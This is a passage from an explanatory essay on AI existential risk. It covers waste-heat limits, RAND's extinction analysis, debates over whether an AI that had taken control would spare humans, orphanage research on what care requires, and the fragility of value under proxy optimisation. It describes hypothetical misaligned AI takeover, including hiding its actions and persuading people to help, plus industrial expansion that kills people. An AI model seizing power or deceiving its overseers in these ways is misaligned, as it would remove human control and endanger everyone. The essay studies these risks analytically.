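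People are still far from producing that much heat. World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of 19 terawatts, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. The Earth absorbs about 121,500 terawatts of sunlight, and 10 per cent of that is about 12,150 terawatts, or 640 times present energy use. Energy use would have to double 9.3 times to reach that level.

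| Doublings of today's energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Rise in effective temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016% | 0.01 K |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.3 K |
| 7 | 2% | 1.3 K |
| 9 | 8% | 5 K |
| 9.3 | 10% | 6 K |
| 10 | 16% | 10 K |
| 11 | 32% | 18 K |

The warming is hard to notice until quite late. Five doublings of energy use would bring it to 32 times today's level and warm the planet by a third of a degree. Six more would bring the warming to 18 K.

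If energy use keeps growing at last year's rate of 1.7 per cent, it will reach the 10 per cent mark in about 380 years. Balbi and Lingam find that a planet like the Earth could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years at a growth rate of 1 per cent. Machines that build more machines might get there much sooner. *The industrial explosion* (2025) estimates that robot technology might double in efficiency every one to four years. Efficiency is different from energy use, but if energy use doubled at that pace, the 9.3 doublings needed to reach the 10 per cent mark would take 9 to 37 years.

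#### Where the energy comes from

The calculation assumes that the energy is additional to the sunlight the Earth already absorbs. That is true of fossil fuels, nuclear power and solar power beamed down from satellites, but mostly untrue of solar panels on the ground. Electricity from a panel in a field later becomes heat, but the field would have absorbed most of the sunlight that hits the panel anyway.

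Solar panels can still warm the planet if they are darker than what they cover. If the Earth reflected 23 per cent of sunlight instead of 30, it would absorb 10 per cent more, and the effective temperature would again rise by 6 K.

But an economy that relied on ground-based solar panels would run out of land before it overheated the planet. Suppose panels are 20 per cent efficient and the ground receives an average of 185 watts of sunlight per square metre. If energy use doubled eight times from today's level, panels would have to cover almost nine-tenths of the Earth's land. So with solar power people would probably lose their farmland first, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story, while with fusion the planet might overheat before they lost it.

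#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation also holds the rest of the climate fixed, so it probably underestimates the warming. Warming melts ice, which exposes darker surfaces, and adds water vapour to the air, which traps more heat. Climate scientists estimate that doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by around 3 °C. At the same rate, 24 watts would warm it by 18 °C. That rate is unreliable so far outside the range scientists have studied, but the surface would probably warm by much more than 7 °C.

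An AI might also have reasons to keep the planet cool. Computers are harder to cool in hot surroundings, so past some point, building more power stations on Earth would heat the planet enough to do the AI more harm than good. It might then shade the planet or move its industry into space. This would protect people only if the temperatures that suited its equipment also suited them.

The largest assumption in the waste-heat calculation is that growth continues at all. The calculation shows that it is physically possible for industry to make the Earth too hot for people, without weapons or hostility, but does not estimate how likely this is.

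### Why people are hard to wipe out

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer of the American research institute RAND, describes an attempt to find out how an AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The three asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

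They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even a nuclear war that used every existing warhead would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. They could not rule out extinction through engineered disease or deliberate heating of the planet, but judged both immensely difficult. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

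Vermeer says that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without human support

He adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

This is good evidence that a single disaster would not easily wipe out humanity. It is weaker evidence about industrial growth, which the team did not study. An economy that took over the farmland would need to control physical systems and run without human workers, but it would not need an objective of causing extinction. It might not need to hide anything either, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story, where everyone can see the solar panels.

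Growth may also continue long after a disaster would have ended. Vermeer argues that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if an AI accelerated it, because people would move to places that were still habitable, including the poles. People could probably survive the first 6 K of warming from waste heat in the same way. But two more doublings of waste heat would take the rise in effective temperature to about 22 K, and by then machines might be using the polar land as well.

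Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that an AI need not be hostile to do great harm, but they hold that anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why nobody intervenes effectively and why scattered populations in different circumstances can't adapt or recover. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, nobody intervenes effectively because people have lost their political power. They say much less about why small groups could not grow food on land that machines had no use for, though they claim only that most of the remaining people die.

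In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to humanity, objected that an AI need not restrict itself to the three methods RAND had studied. It also argued that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next.

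The Dutch example supports the claim that taking control requires far less killing than extinction does. It doesn't show that extinction would follow, and most of the Dutch population survived the occupation. Whether people survived a loss of control to AI would depend on what the AI then did with the planet, and therefore on whether it had any reason to spare them.

### The price of sparing the Earth

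The Sun radiates in every direction, and the Earth receives only the light that falls on its disc. This fraction is

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)²

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and d is its distance from the Sun, 149.6 million km. The result is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI could in theory surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, and leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight at almost no cost. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth and would leave it alone.

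Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that the AI would still be giving something up, even if the amount was small. Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and 4.5 parts in ten billion of that is $77. He wouldn't notice losing $77, but he would still need a reason to give it to a stranger. An AI that left a gap in its collectors would have slightly less energy for everything else, and one that cared nothing for people would have no reason to accept this. Likewise, the steel machine lets everyone die to gain another 30 units when it already has a million.

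Some readers pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is over a million times $77. But he chose the causes himself. Yudkowsky claims only that the size of the solar system does not make an AI safe unless the AI cares about somebody on Earth.

In *But why would the AI kill us* (2023), Nate Soares answers people who expect a completely indifferent AI to mine asteroids instead. He argues that it could use both the asteroids and the Earth, and would leave living things alone only if taking their energy used more resources than the energy was worth. Soares recalls, without having checked it for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. If he is right, the land and the sunlight would be far more valuable to an AI than the organisms.

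Soares adds that the Earth would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun. That may be wrong, since collectors inside the Earth's orbit would radiate their waste heat as infrared, some of which would reach the Earth. But plants cannot grow on infrared, so people would starve unless somebody supplied lamps for growing crops.

The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion applies to an AI that already controls the solar system. An AI that had only just taken over would have little industry outside the Earth, and leaving the Earth alone would mean giving up most of its nearby resources. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore measures the AI's loss as a delay in its expansion. If industry doubles every year, halving the resources available to it sets it back by one year. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay expansion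 by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

Even a year's delay would lose very little for an AI that plans to settle other galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach over billions of years. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach.

### Would slight kindness be enough?

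Like Yudkowsky, Greenblatt expects everyone to die if AIs have effectively all the power and no motive to spare people. He thinks the deaths would probably be a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks even a very weak motive might be enough to prevent them, because sparing people would take so few resources.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has argued that such a motive is fairly likely. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they care a little about weaker creatures. He thinks humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to respecting those creatures' preferences. AI systems learn by imitating people, and developers reward them for being kind, or at least for seeming so. Christiano doubts that they would end up a million times less kind than humans. He still puts the chance that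 an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

Soares disagrees because he thinks there are many ways to care slightly about weaker beings, and few of them would leave people alive and well. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes exactly as stated, and only those who worded them most carefully would survive. Soares thinks that getting a very capable AI to care about people even a tiny bit, in the right way, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. His argument applies the fragility of value to a much smaller demand than full alignment. Christiano's argument is more persuasive if the aim is only survival, because many kinds of concern for people would include not killing them.

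#### Why a small share may not be a small sacrifice

A weak motive may get none of the resources rather than a small share. Suppose the steel machine scores one point for each unit of steel and a bonus if people survive. Sparing them means giving up 30 units, so the machine will do it only if the bonus is more than 30 points. This is true whether it has 100 units or a million, because each unit is always worth one point.

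Now suppose that its score for steel is the natural logarithm of the number of units, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sparing people then lowers the score by ln(80 ÷ 50), or 0.47, if the machine has 100 units, but by only ln(999,980 ÷ 999,950), or 0.00003, if it has a million. A bonus of 0.001 for sparing people would therefore lead the machine to spare everybody if it had a million units, but nobody if it had 100.

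The argument that an AI could spare people by giving up very little is strongest for an AI of the second kind. An AI of the first kind would lose whatever it could have built with the resources it gave up. A billionth of the reachable galaxies might include an entire galaxy, and the AI would have to care about people more than it cared about what it could build with that galaxy.

The table sets out what different motives would imply for people as an AI's industry grew.

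| The AI's motives | What probably happens to people |
|---|---|
| It gives people no weight and can always use more resources | They die |
| It gives people no weight but needs only limited resources | They live if its activities happen not to disturb them |
| It gives people slight weight, and extra resources matter less and less to it | They live, unless it is in a hurry or in a race |
| It gives people slight weight, and extra resources always matter as much | They live only if that weight exceeds the full cost |

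Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the AI being like the one in the first row. He argues that competition will tend to produce such an AI, because a company whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that an AI with many goals would fit the first row if it could always advance even one of them a little further with more energy. Greenblatt's more hopeful conclusion depends mainly on the AI being like the one in the third row.

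Greenblatt lists several ways in which slight kindness could fail to protect people. An impatient AI might be very reluctant to wait a month. Several AIs might be racing one another, and any that stopped to protect people would lose much of its share. An AI might also never get round to protecting people because it mattered so little to it, as people often fail to do small favours they would be glad to do.

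He estimates an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. This gives about a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that slight motives exist and suffice. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, he puts the chance that industrial expansion causes extinction at 15 per cent. Adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people, he estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die. All these figures assume that misaligned AIs have already seized power.

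Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, and the 70 per cent result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance of at least a slight motive. One commenter accepted the basic argument but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would reduce the result to 12 per cent or less. Nobody has observed an AI with this much power, so there is little evidence for either estimate.

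### Trading for survival

People might also hope to survive by trading with a powerful AI. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. If each country specialises and they trade, Freedonia saves one hour of work out of 26 and Sylvania saves five out of 50.

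But Ricardo's principle compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both sides continue to exist. It does not guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to survive, or that the stronger side will prefer trade to taking its land. Horses could still pull carts after the car was invented, but for most owners the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people are in the same position, still able to work but unable to earn enough for food.

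Some of Yudkowsky's readers replied that taking things by force has serious drawbacks. People would fight back, and other AIs might distrust one that broke its agreements. Since the materials in human bodies are easy to find elsewhere, even a small loss could outweigh the gain from violence. This is reasonable for AIs roughly as powerful as the people and institutions around them. These deterrents would protect people less from an AI that could win with almost no losses, and little from one that legally outbid them for farmland.

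Greenblatt also considers whether an AI might keep humans alive for the sake of other beings' rewards. It might one day meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. It might also bargain with distant beings it could never contact, if each side could predict what the other would do. Only a small fraction of those beings would need to care about humans, but the AI would also have to value what they offered. Greenblatt thinks some powerful beings would very likely care about things like human survival, but he admits they might have better uses for their resources.

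Whatever its motive for keeping people alive, an AI that cared only slightly would tend to act on it using as few resources as possible. Keeping people alive in a shelter takes fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Greenblatt says that an AI with an extremely weak motive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while the survivors lived indoors. They would have air, food, light and heat, and presumably water, but would depend on the AI for all of it.

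## If everyone were kept alive, what could still be missing?

Around 2000, Romania kept tens of thousands of abandoned children in state institutions. The children had food, shelter and basic medical care, but very little individual attention. Staff worked in shifts, and the children all ate, slept and used the toilet at set times. The institutions supplied roughly what the steel company ordered, plus water and medicine, so the children's development is evidence of what such an order leaves out.

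### Food and shelter without a family

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial that has compared foster care with institutional care. Its American researchers screened 187 children in all six of Bucharest's institutions for young children and excluded 51 for medical reasons. The other 136 were between 6 and 31 months old. The researchers drew numbers from a hat to assign half of them to foster families and half to continued institutional care. The city had almost no foster care, so the researchers recruited and paid 56 families themselves. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their parents.

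Drawing lots mattered because families may choose healthier children to adopt. In earlier studies, this could have made family life look more beneficial than it was.

The table gives the children's average scores on tests of mental development and IQ, on which a typical child scores about 100.

| Age at the test | Assigned to an institution | Assigned to foster care | Always lived with parents |
|---|---|---|---|
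| 3½ years | 77 | 86 | 103 |
| 4½ years | 73 | 81 | 109 |
| 18 years | 65 | 73 | 95 |

The researchers used different tests at different ages, so the lower scores at 18 don't mean anyone lost ability. In *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) found a 9-point advantage for foster care at age 18. The gap between both groups and the children who grew up with their parents is much larger but harder to interpret. For example, those children weighed over half a kilogram more at birth, and their mothers may have had better care in pregnancy.

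By the age of 4½, only 20 of the 68 children assigned to institutions still lived in one, because the Romanian authorities had moved others to families and some had left the study. The researchers still compared the original randomly assigned groups, so their figures probably understate the harm of spending a whole childhood in an institution.

*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combined 7,088 observations of 130 of the children between infancy and late adolescence. Foster care raised IQ, increased body size and reduced symptoms of anxiety and depression. Its largest effect was on reactive attachment disorder, in which a child rarely seeks or accepts comfort from caregivers. It made no clear difference to symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

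*Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports how well the participants could communicate, get on with people and look after themselves at about 18. On average, those assigned to foster care functioned like typical 15-year-olds, and those assigned to institutions like typical 12-and-a-half-year-olds. But *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026) found that at about 22 the foster care group had a higher body mass index and larger waists, which raise the risk of heart disease and diabetes.

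#### Could it have been the food?

Humphreys and colleagues can't rule out that the foster families fed the children better or sent them to better schools. They found that the quality of care each child received in early childhood statistically accounted for about half of the difference in IQ at 18. But the quality of care was not randomly assigned, so families who gave more attention may have differed in other ways.

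A project in St Petersburg provides better evidence on this point because it changed how carers behaved without changing nutrition, medical care, sanitation or safety. The children had fewer carers, who stayed with them more consistently and responded to them more warmly. *Early Caregiver-Child Interaction and Children's Development* reports substantial gains in the children's physical, mental and social development.

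McCall, Groark and colleagues (2022), in *Case report*, describe a small attempt to do the same in Kazakhstan. Groups in the institutions there had about 12 children and 9 to 12 carers, usually different ones each day. The new wards had six or seven children and two main carers. Of the six babies who entered the finished wards in their first year, four caught up a lot in height. A baby who had been shorter than about 98 per cent of children of the same age could reach the average. There was no control group and the numbers are tiny, but the result fits the findings from St Petersburg. Physical growth seems to depend partly on how adults treat a child, and not only on food and health.

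#### What the children's results can establish

The trial is good evidence that food, shelter and medicine are not enough for a small child to develop normally. It is much weaker evidence about adults who grew up in families and then lost their freedom or their friends. It also doesn't show what an AI would do. The Romanian institutions had too few staff, but nobody had a reason to remove whatever affection the children still received, whereas an optimiser would have one if it could put the carers' time to another use.

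The results also fit the claim that value is complex better than the claim that it is fragile. Children without a stable carer lost a great deal, but foster families restored part of it, and the lives of the children who were not fostered were not worthless. A hedonist could accept all of these findings, since a secure attachment might matter only because it makes people happier and more capable.

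### Three minds with one value missing

Whether healthy, well-treated adults could still lack something important depends on what makes a life go well. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse distinguish three main accounts in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). Hedonists hold that only good and bad experiences matter. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, are also good for people in their own right.

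Which of these three accounts we accept seldom affects practical decisions today, because money, education and health usually improve a life by all three standards. It would greatly affect the decisions of anyone who could design new kinds of mind. Yudkowsky imagines three such minds in *Value is Fragile*, each with nearly all human values but lacking one.

| What the mind doesn't value | What it pursues instead | What the future lacks | Who might deny that this is a loss |
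|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | One excellent experience, repeated forever | Variety and learning | Hedonists |
| Contact with reality | The feelings of discovery, love and helping others | Real discoveries, lovers and friends | Hedonists |
| Consciousness | Real discoveries and achievements | Anyone to enjoy them | Some preference-satisfaction and objective-list theorists |

#### Repetition

Suppose the best experience the first mind can find is an afternoon by the sea, and it replays that afternoon until the end of time. If every repetition is as pleasant as the first, a hedonist should think that a billion afternoons are a billion times as good as one. A preference-satisfaction theorist might also approve, since the mind is getting what it wants. Yudkowsky thinks that nearly all the value has gone, because nothing new ever happens and the mind never learns anything.

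#### The experience machine

The second mind feels that it has made an important discovery or found the perfect lover, but it hasn't. Yudkowsky says that it has become its own experience machine. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced that idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He concluded that they care about actually doing things and about what kind of person they are, as well as how their lives feel.

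People may also refuse simply because they don't want to leave the life they know. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave it for a real life nothing like the one they remembered. Roughly half chose to stay. That weakens Nozick's argument, since many people seem willing to live with an illusion once it contains everyone they love. But the other half would have given up a familiar life largely because it was not real, which is hard to explain if only experiences matter to people.

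An AI with the objective of making people feel happy and fulfilled would have good reason to build Nozick's experience machine, since real achievements are much harder to arrange than the feeling of them. Preference-satisfaction theorists would usually object on behalf of people alive today, because someone who wants to help a friend doesn't get what they want if the friend isn't real. But if the AI first changed people so that they wanted only the feelings, this objection would no longer apply to their later lives.

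#### Consciousness

The third mind makes real discoveries, but it has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible, because he still finds consciousness confusing. A hedonist, who might be content with the other two futures, would see no value in this one. To value it, one would have to think that satisfying a preference is good even if the agent feels nothing, or that knowledge is worth having even when nobody is aware of having it.

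Keeping people alive and awake would prevent a future with no consciousness, but it would not determine what the AI built everywhere else, which might be nearly all of the universe it could reach.

Only someone who counted the satisfied preferences of every possible agent could be happy with all three futures. They would also have to welcome a universe full of paperclips if a paperclip maximiser had wanted it. So most people who reject the value claim in one of these cases hold a theory of welfare that supports it in another.

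### Would a capable mind get bored anyway?

In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky says that losing sympathy, consciousness or the dislike of repetition would destroy most of the future's expected value. But many readers have argued that AI designers need not worry about boredom, because any intelligent system would have to develop it.

All learners have to choose between *exploiting* what they know and *exploring* alternatives. A person choosing a restaurant, for example, can go back to the best one they have tried or try a new one that may be better or worse. Never exploring could mean missing a much better restaurant, while a person who tries a new one every time will eat many bad meals. Boredom pushes people to explore. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that looking for information is so important to learning that organisms may have come to value it for its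 own sake and to dislike activities that teach them nothing. One reader concluded that human boredom roughly approximates the best possible way of exploring, and that a superintelligent AI would have a better approximation, and so a better kind of boredom.

Yudkowsky accepts that a capable AI would explore, but expects it to stop once exploring would lose more than it gains on average. Suppose a machine has 1,000 days to make paperclips and already has a method that makes 100 a day. The only better method makes 110 a day. Each day of searching has a one in ten chance of finding it, but the machine makes no paperclips that day. On the first day, searching loses 100 paperclips and gains an average of 999 (a tenth of 10 extra paperclips on each of the 999 remaining days). The machine therefore searches, and will probably find the better method within two weeks. It then uses that method every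 day until the end, because there is nothing left to find. If it were still searching with 100 days to go, it would stop, since another day's search would gain only 99 paperclips on average.

People value novelty for its own sake. Evolution may have given them boredom to make them look for better food and safer places to live, but they still want new songs after they have heard their favourite. Yudkowsky compares this to sex, which people enjoy even when they use contraception.

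#### Problems that never run out

The machine in the example had only one thing to discover, but the real universe is far more complicated. Critics of Yudkowsky's reply cite mathematical proofs that no single method can solve every case of certain problems. If making paperclips depended on such problems, a maximiser would always have something interesting left to work on.

Defenders of the reply say that a maximiser can usually ignore problems it doesn't need to solve. They add that play in many games becomes less varied as it approaches perfection. Beginners have few good strategies and fairly strong players have many, but perfect players may have only one. People who race to finish video games sometimes discover that the quickest route is to twitch on the spot until a bug carries them to the end, which is an interesting discovery but only has to be made once.

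Yudkowsky's reply seems right for a machine with a simple objective in a stable environment. It is less convincing if the environment keeps changing, or if intelligent rivals learn the machine's habits, because the machine might then have to keep exploring indefinitely. But even then, it would look only for what helped it achieve its objective. The steel machine might try thousands of new furnace designs without ever giving the people in its cells a new book.

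#### Getting boredom slightly wrong

Boredom is also harder to describe than it looks. People don't get bored with breathing or with being able to think, and Yudkowsky argues that they shouldn't. He says they should want novelty somewhere between these constants and trivial details, in activities that can teach them something. Playing the same level of a video game forever would be dull even if the colours changed slightly each time. A mind that counted each new shade as a new game would dislike repetition and still play that one level forever.

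Some of his readers doubted that people want as much novelty as he thinks. One observed that many people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year, and another that some can play the same racing game thousands of times and love it. A third replied that even the most settled life changes more from year to year than it appears from outside. None described anyone who wanted to relive a single afternoon forever. People may therefore agree that endless repetition would be terrible but still disagree widely about how much variety is enough.

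### Do goods add up or multiply?

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a model, which Yudkowsky doesn't, of how losing a single value could ruin the future. They suggest that the future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their sum.

Suppose there are six goods, each with a level between zero and 100 per cent. The table compares the average of these levels, in which the goods add up, with their product.

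| Levels of the six goods | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All six at 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Five at 100%, one at 50% | 92% | 50% |
| All six at 90% | 90% | 53% |
| Five at 100%, one at zero | 83% | 0% |

A future with five of the goods at full level and one missing has lost only a sixth of its value if the values of the goods are added together, but all of it if they are multiplied. The third row may be more worrying, because a civilisation could do well at everything it attempted and still miss nearly half of what was possible.

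MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the case where each factor is equally likely to have any level between zero and 100 per cent. With N independent factors, the average value of the product is (1/2)ᴺ, or about 3 per cent with five factors. Only one future in a thousand exceeds about 48 per cent. Three-quarters of futures fall below 3.4 per cent, less than a fourteenth of that level.

Like the earlier calculation about 20 conditions for survival, this one depends on the factors being independent and on how finely one divides them.

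#### Which goods can ruin the rest

MacAskill and Moorhouse support the multiplicative model with the example of someone whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. That one problem might make their life closer to an average life than to the best. The example shows that goods can depend on one another, since it is hard to enjoy friends or music while in constant pain. But such a person's life is usually still well above zero, so the example suggests that one problem can remove much of a life's value, not all of it.

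Multiplying the levels of each value to measure a world's worth leads to odd conclusions. A world of free, happy and loving people with no sense of beauty would be worth the same as no world at all. A simple product also fails when levels are negative, because two terrible features would multiply to give a positive result.

It seems more plausible that a few goods multiply the value of the others and most only add to the total. Suppose the value of a future is the level of consciousness multiplied by the average of the other five goods. A future without consciousness is then worth nothing, because there is nobody for whom anything could go well. A future without novelty keeps 80 per cent of its value. On this model Yudkowsky is right about the mind without consciousness and probably wrong about the mind without boredom. To defend his claim that several different losses could each destroy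 the value of a future, he would have to show that at least one more good multiplies the others as consciousness does. He and other people have strong intuitions about endless repetition, which are some evidence that novelty does, but a hedonist is unlikely to share them.

### How much can a good world lose?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a utopia could miss most of the value that humanity might have achieved. In the *common-sense utopia* they describe, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy and able to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer.

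People in a future where everyone is kept alive might own conscious digital minds as property and treat them much worse than they could. Their lives might be nearly identical when diversity matters, or their laws might ban the best experiences available. They might be wrong about what makes a life good, living only for pleasure when other things matter too, or devoting themselves to art and friendship when only pleasure matters. Most of them could still be content and see nothing wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people in many past societies accepted slavery and the subjection of women, and that farms today keep tens of billions of animals in misery.

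These comparisons use a scale on which extinction scores 0 and the best future humanity could realistically hope for scores 1. A future scores 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future mostly great if it scores above 0.5, and conclude that such futures are rare on most plausible moral views.

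#### Why size matters so much

On some views, value rises in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of the possible value. The common-sense utopia, which may never leave the solar system, would achieve far less.

Other views set a limit on how good a future can be, so a large civilisation might come close to the maximum without using everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these views can also be very demanding, depending on how they treat bad things. Suppose that one flourishing solar system is halfway to the limit, and that suffering has a separate, equal limit. A civilisation around 10²² stars could be almost at the maximum for good things, but if just one of those stars were as bad as the others were good, its suffering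 would cancel half of the total. If the bad is instead subtracted from the good before the limit applies, one terrible star makes almost no difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this second method leads to an easygoing view, but they find the method implausible because one extra good solar system could turn a universe of evenly balanced joy and misery from no better than extinction into a mostly great future.

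#### The easygoing view

Many people would say that a world of safety, abundance and freedom is already very good, and that how people choose to live in it hardly matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this view *easygoing liberalism*. They concede that it is naturally appealing and that the futures they rate lower could be wonderful in absolute terms.

A low score on their scale can be misleading. If the best possible future is a billion times better than the common-sense utopia, the utopia scores one-billionth, but the comparison doesn't make its hundred billion people any less happy. Someone who took the score literally would have to swap that world for a gamble with a one in 100,000 chance of the best future and extinction otherwise. Few people would accept the swap, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that views that favour it can seem fanatical.

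They suggest that people overestimate how close they are to an ideal world because their expectations rise whenever things improve. Rising expectations could also make people underestimate how good their world is. If they would find something lacking in any world they got used to, their dissatisfaction is poor evidence that the world has lost most of its value.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider someone who is unsure which view is right and divides their confidence equally between three. The common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two of them and almost nothing on the third. The average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views, and other ways of comparing them can reverse which gamble looks better.

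*No Easy Eutopia* therefore supports a different claim from Yudkowsky's prediction of a nearly worthless future. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a future could be far worse than the best one, but such a future could still be much better than the present. They also judge a future by whatever moral view is correct, while true utility depends on the standards of the people concerned. By those standards, the common-sense utopia might be nearly perfect, at least if the digital minds are also satisfied with it.

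Even easygoing liberals would reject the steel company's order, however, because it doesn't leave people free to choose how they live.

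## How exact must a description of human values be?

The best-known examples of fragile value leave something out completely. Each of Yudkowsky's three minds lacks one value, and the steel company's order omits water. In 2019 Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, objected that people make this kind of mistake when they write lists. In her view, a system that learned what human flourishing looks like from a great many examples would more likely be slightly wrong about everything, which might do little harm.

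Grace compared describing values to describing faces. Someone describing a face in words may forget to mention nostrils, and a picture drawn from the description will have none. Software that has learned from photographs produces faces that are slightly wrong but nearly always have nostrils. She also doubted that written descriptions have to be so poor. The usual examples come from a writer who spent an hour imagining someone else's mistakes, and a hundred people working for a hundred years might produce a description that is quite close to right.

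But producing a typical face is different from searching for whatever scores highest as a face. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that would score as high as possible with software that recognises objects in photographs. They found patches of static that the software labelled a robin or a cheetah with more than 99 per cent confidence. A machine that maximised a learned description of flourishing might likewise find outcomes that score highly but involve no flourishing.

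Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind attainable utility preservation, thought the question Grace and her critics were debating was incomplete. He saw fragility as how much worse the outcome gets when the values that shape it change a little. That depends on which changes one considers and on how values turn into outcomes. For example, the railway agent's one mistake does almost no harm if the agent has little optimising power but a great deal if it has a lot. Two people could therefore agree about what humans value and still disagree about fragility, because one expects a single all-powerful maximiser and the other expects many limited systems that people keep adjusting.

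"A little" also needs defining. Another of Grace's readers pointed out that two descriptions a person finds nearly identical may be far apart in the terms a machine uses. Nobody knows how to measure the kind of closeness people have in mind.

### When small errors are harmless

For one measure of closeness, there is a reassuring result. Let U be true utility and P the proxy, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that P is never wrong by more than e about any state the machine could bring about. Let a be the best state by people's standards and b the state with the highest proxy score, which the machine will choose. Then:

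1. U(b) ≥ P(b) − e, because the proxy is wrong about b by at most e.
2. P(b) ≥ P(a), because b has the highest proxy score.
3. P(a) ≥ U(a) − e, because the proxy is wrong about a by at most e.

Together these give

U(b) ≥ U(a) − 2e

so maximising the proxy loses at most 2e, however powerful the machine is. If e is 0.05, people lose at most a tenth of the scale.

Humanity can survive even quite large errors in the proxy. Suppose extinction scores 0, the best attainable state scores 1, and the proxy's score for any outcome may be off by up to 0.4. Extinction then gets a proxy score of at most 0.4 and the best state gets at least 0.6, so the machine will not choose extinction. The railway agent is wrong about only one outcome, but it is wrong by 1.0. In that case the formula only limits the loss to 2, which guarantees nothing on a scale that only goes up to 1.

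Grace's intuition is therefore correct for a description that is slightly wrong everywhere. The difficulty is knowing that a description is only slightly wrong in places nobody has looked. Suppose a heating company surveys homes kept at 16 to 20 °C. Unknown to the company, people's rating of a room at T degrees is 100 − (T − 22)², so they are happiest at 22. The company fits a straight line to its data:

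predicted rating = 82 + 8 × (T − 18)

The line is wrong by at most 2 points at the five whole-degree temperatures in the survey. The company then tells a machine to maximise the predicted rating, and the machine makes the rooms as hot as it can.

| Hottest the machine can make the rooms | Predicted rating | True rating |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 98 | 96 |
| 24 °C | 130 | 96 |
| 30 °C | 178 | 36 |
| 40 °C | 258 | −224 |

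The survey was accurate, and a weak heater would have worked well with it. A stronger heater does harm because the line keeps rising at temperatures that no household in the survey tried. More data from homes at 16 to 20 °C would not have helped much. An AI that could redesign minds or rebuild a planet would have to rely on its description of human values in situations where there are no surveys.

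### What tests cannot rule out

Cross and colleagues study how much a test would have to establish before it was safe to deploy a maximiser. In their model, researchers train an agent, check that its values are close enough to human values by some standard, and deploy it without further correction.

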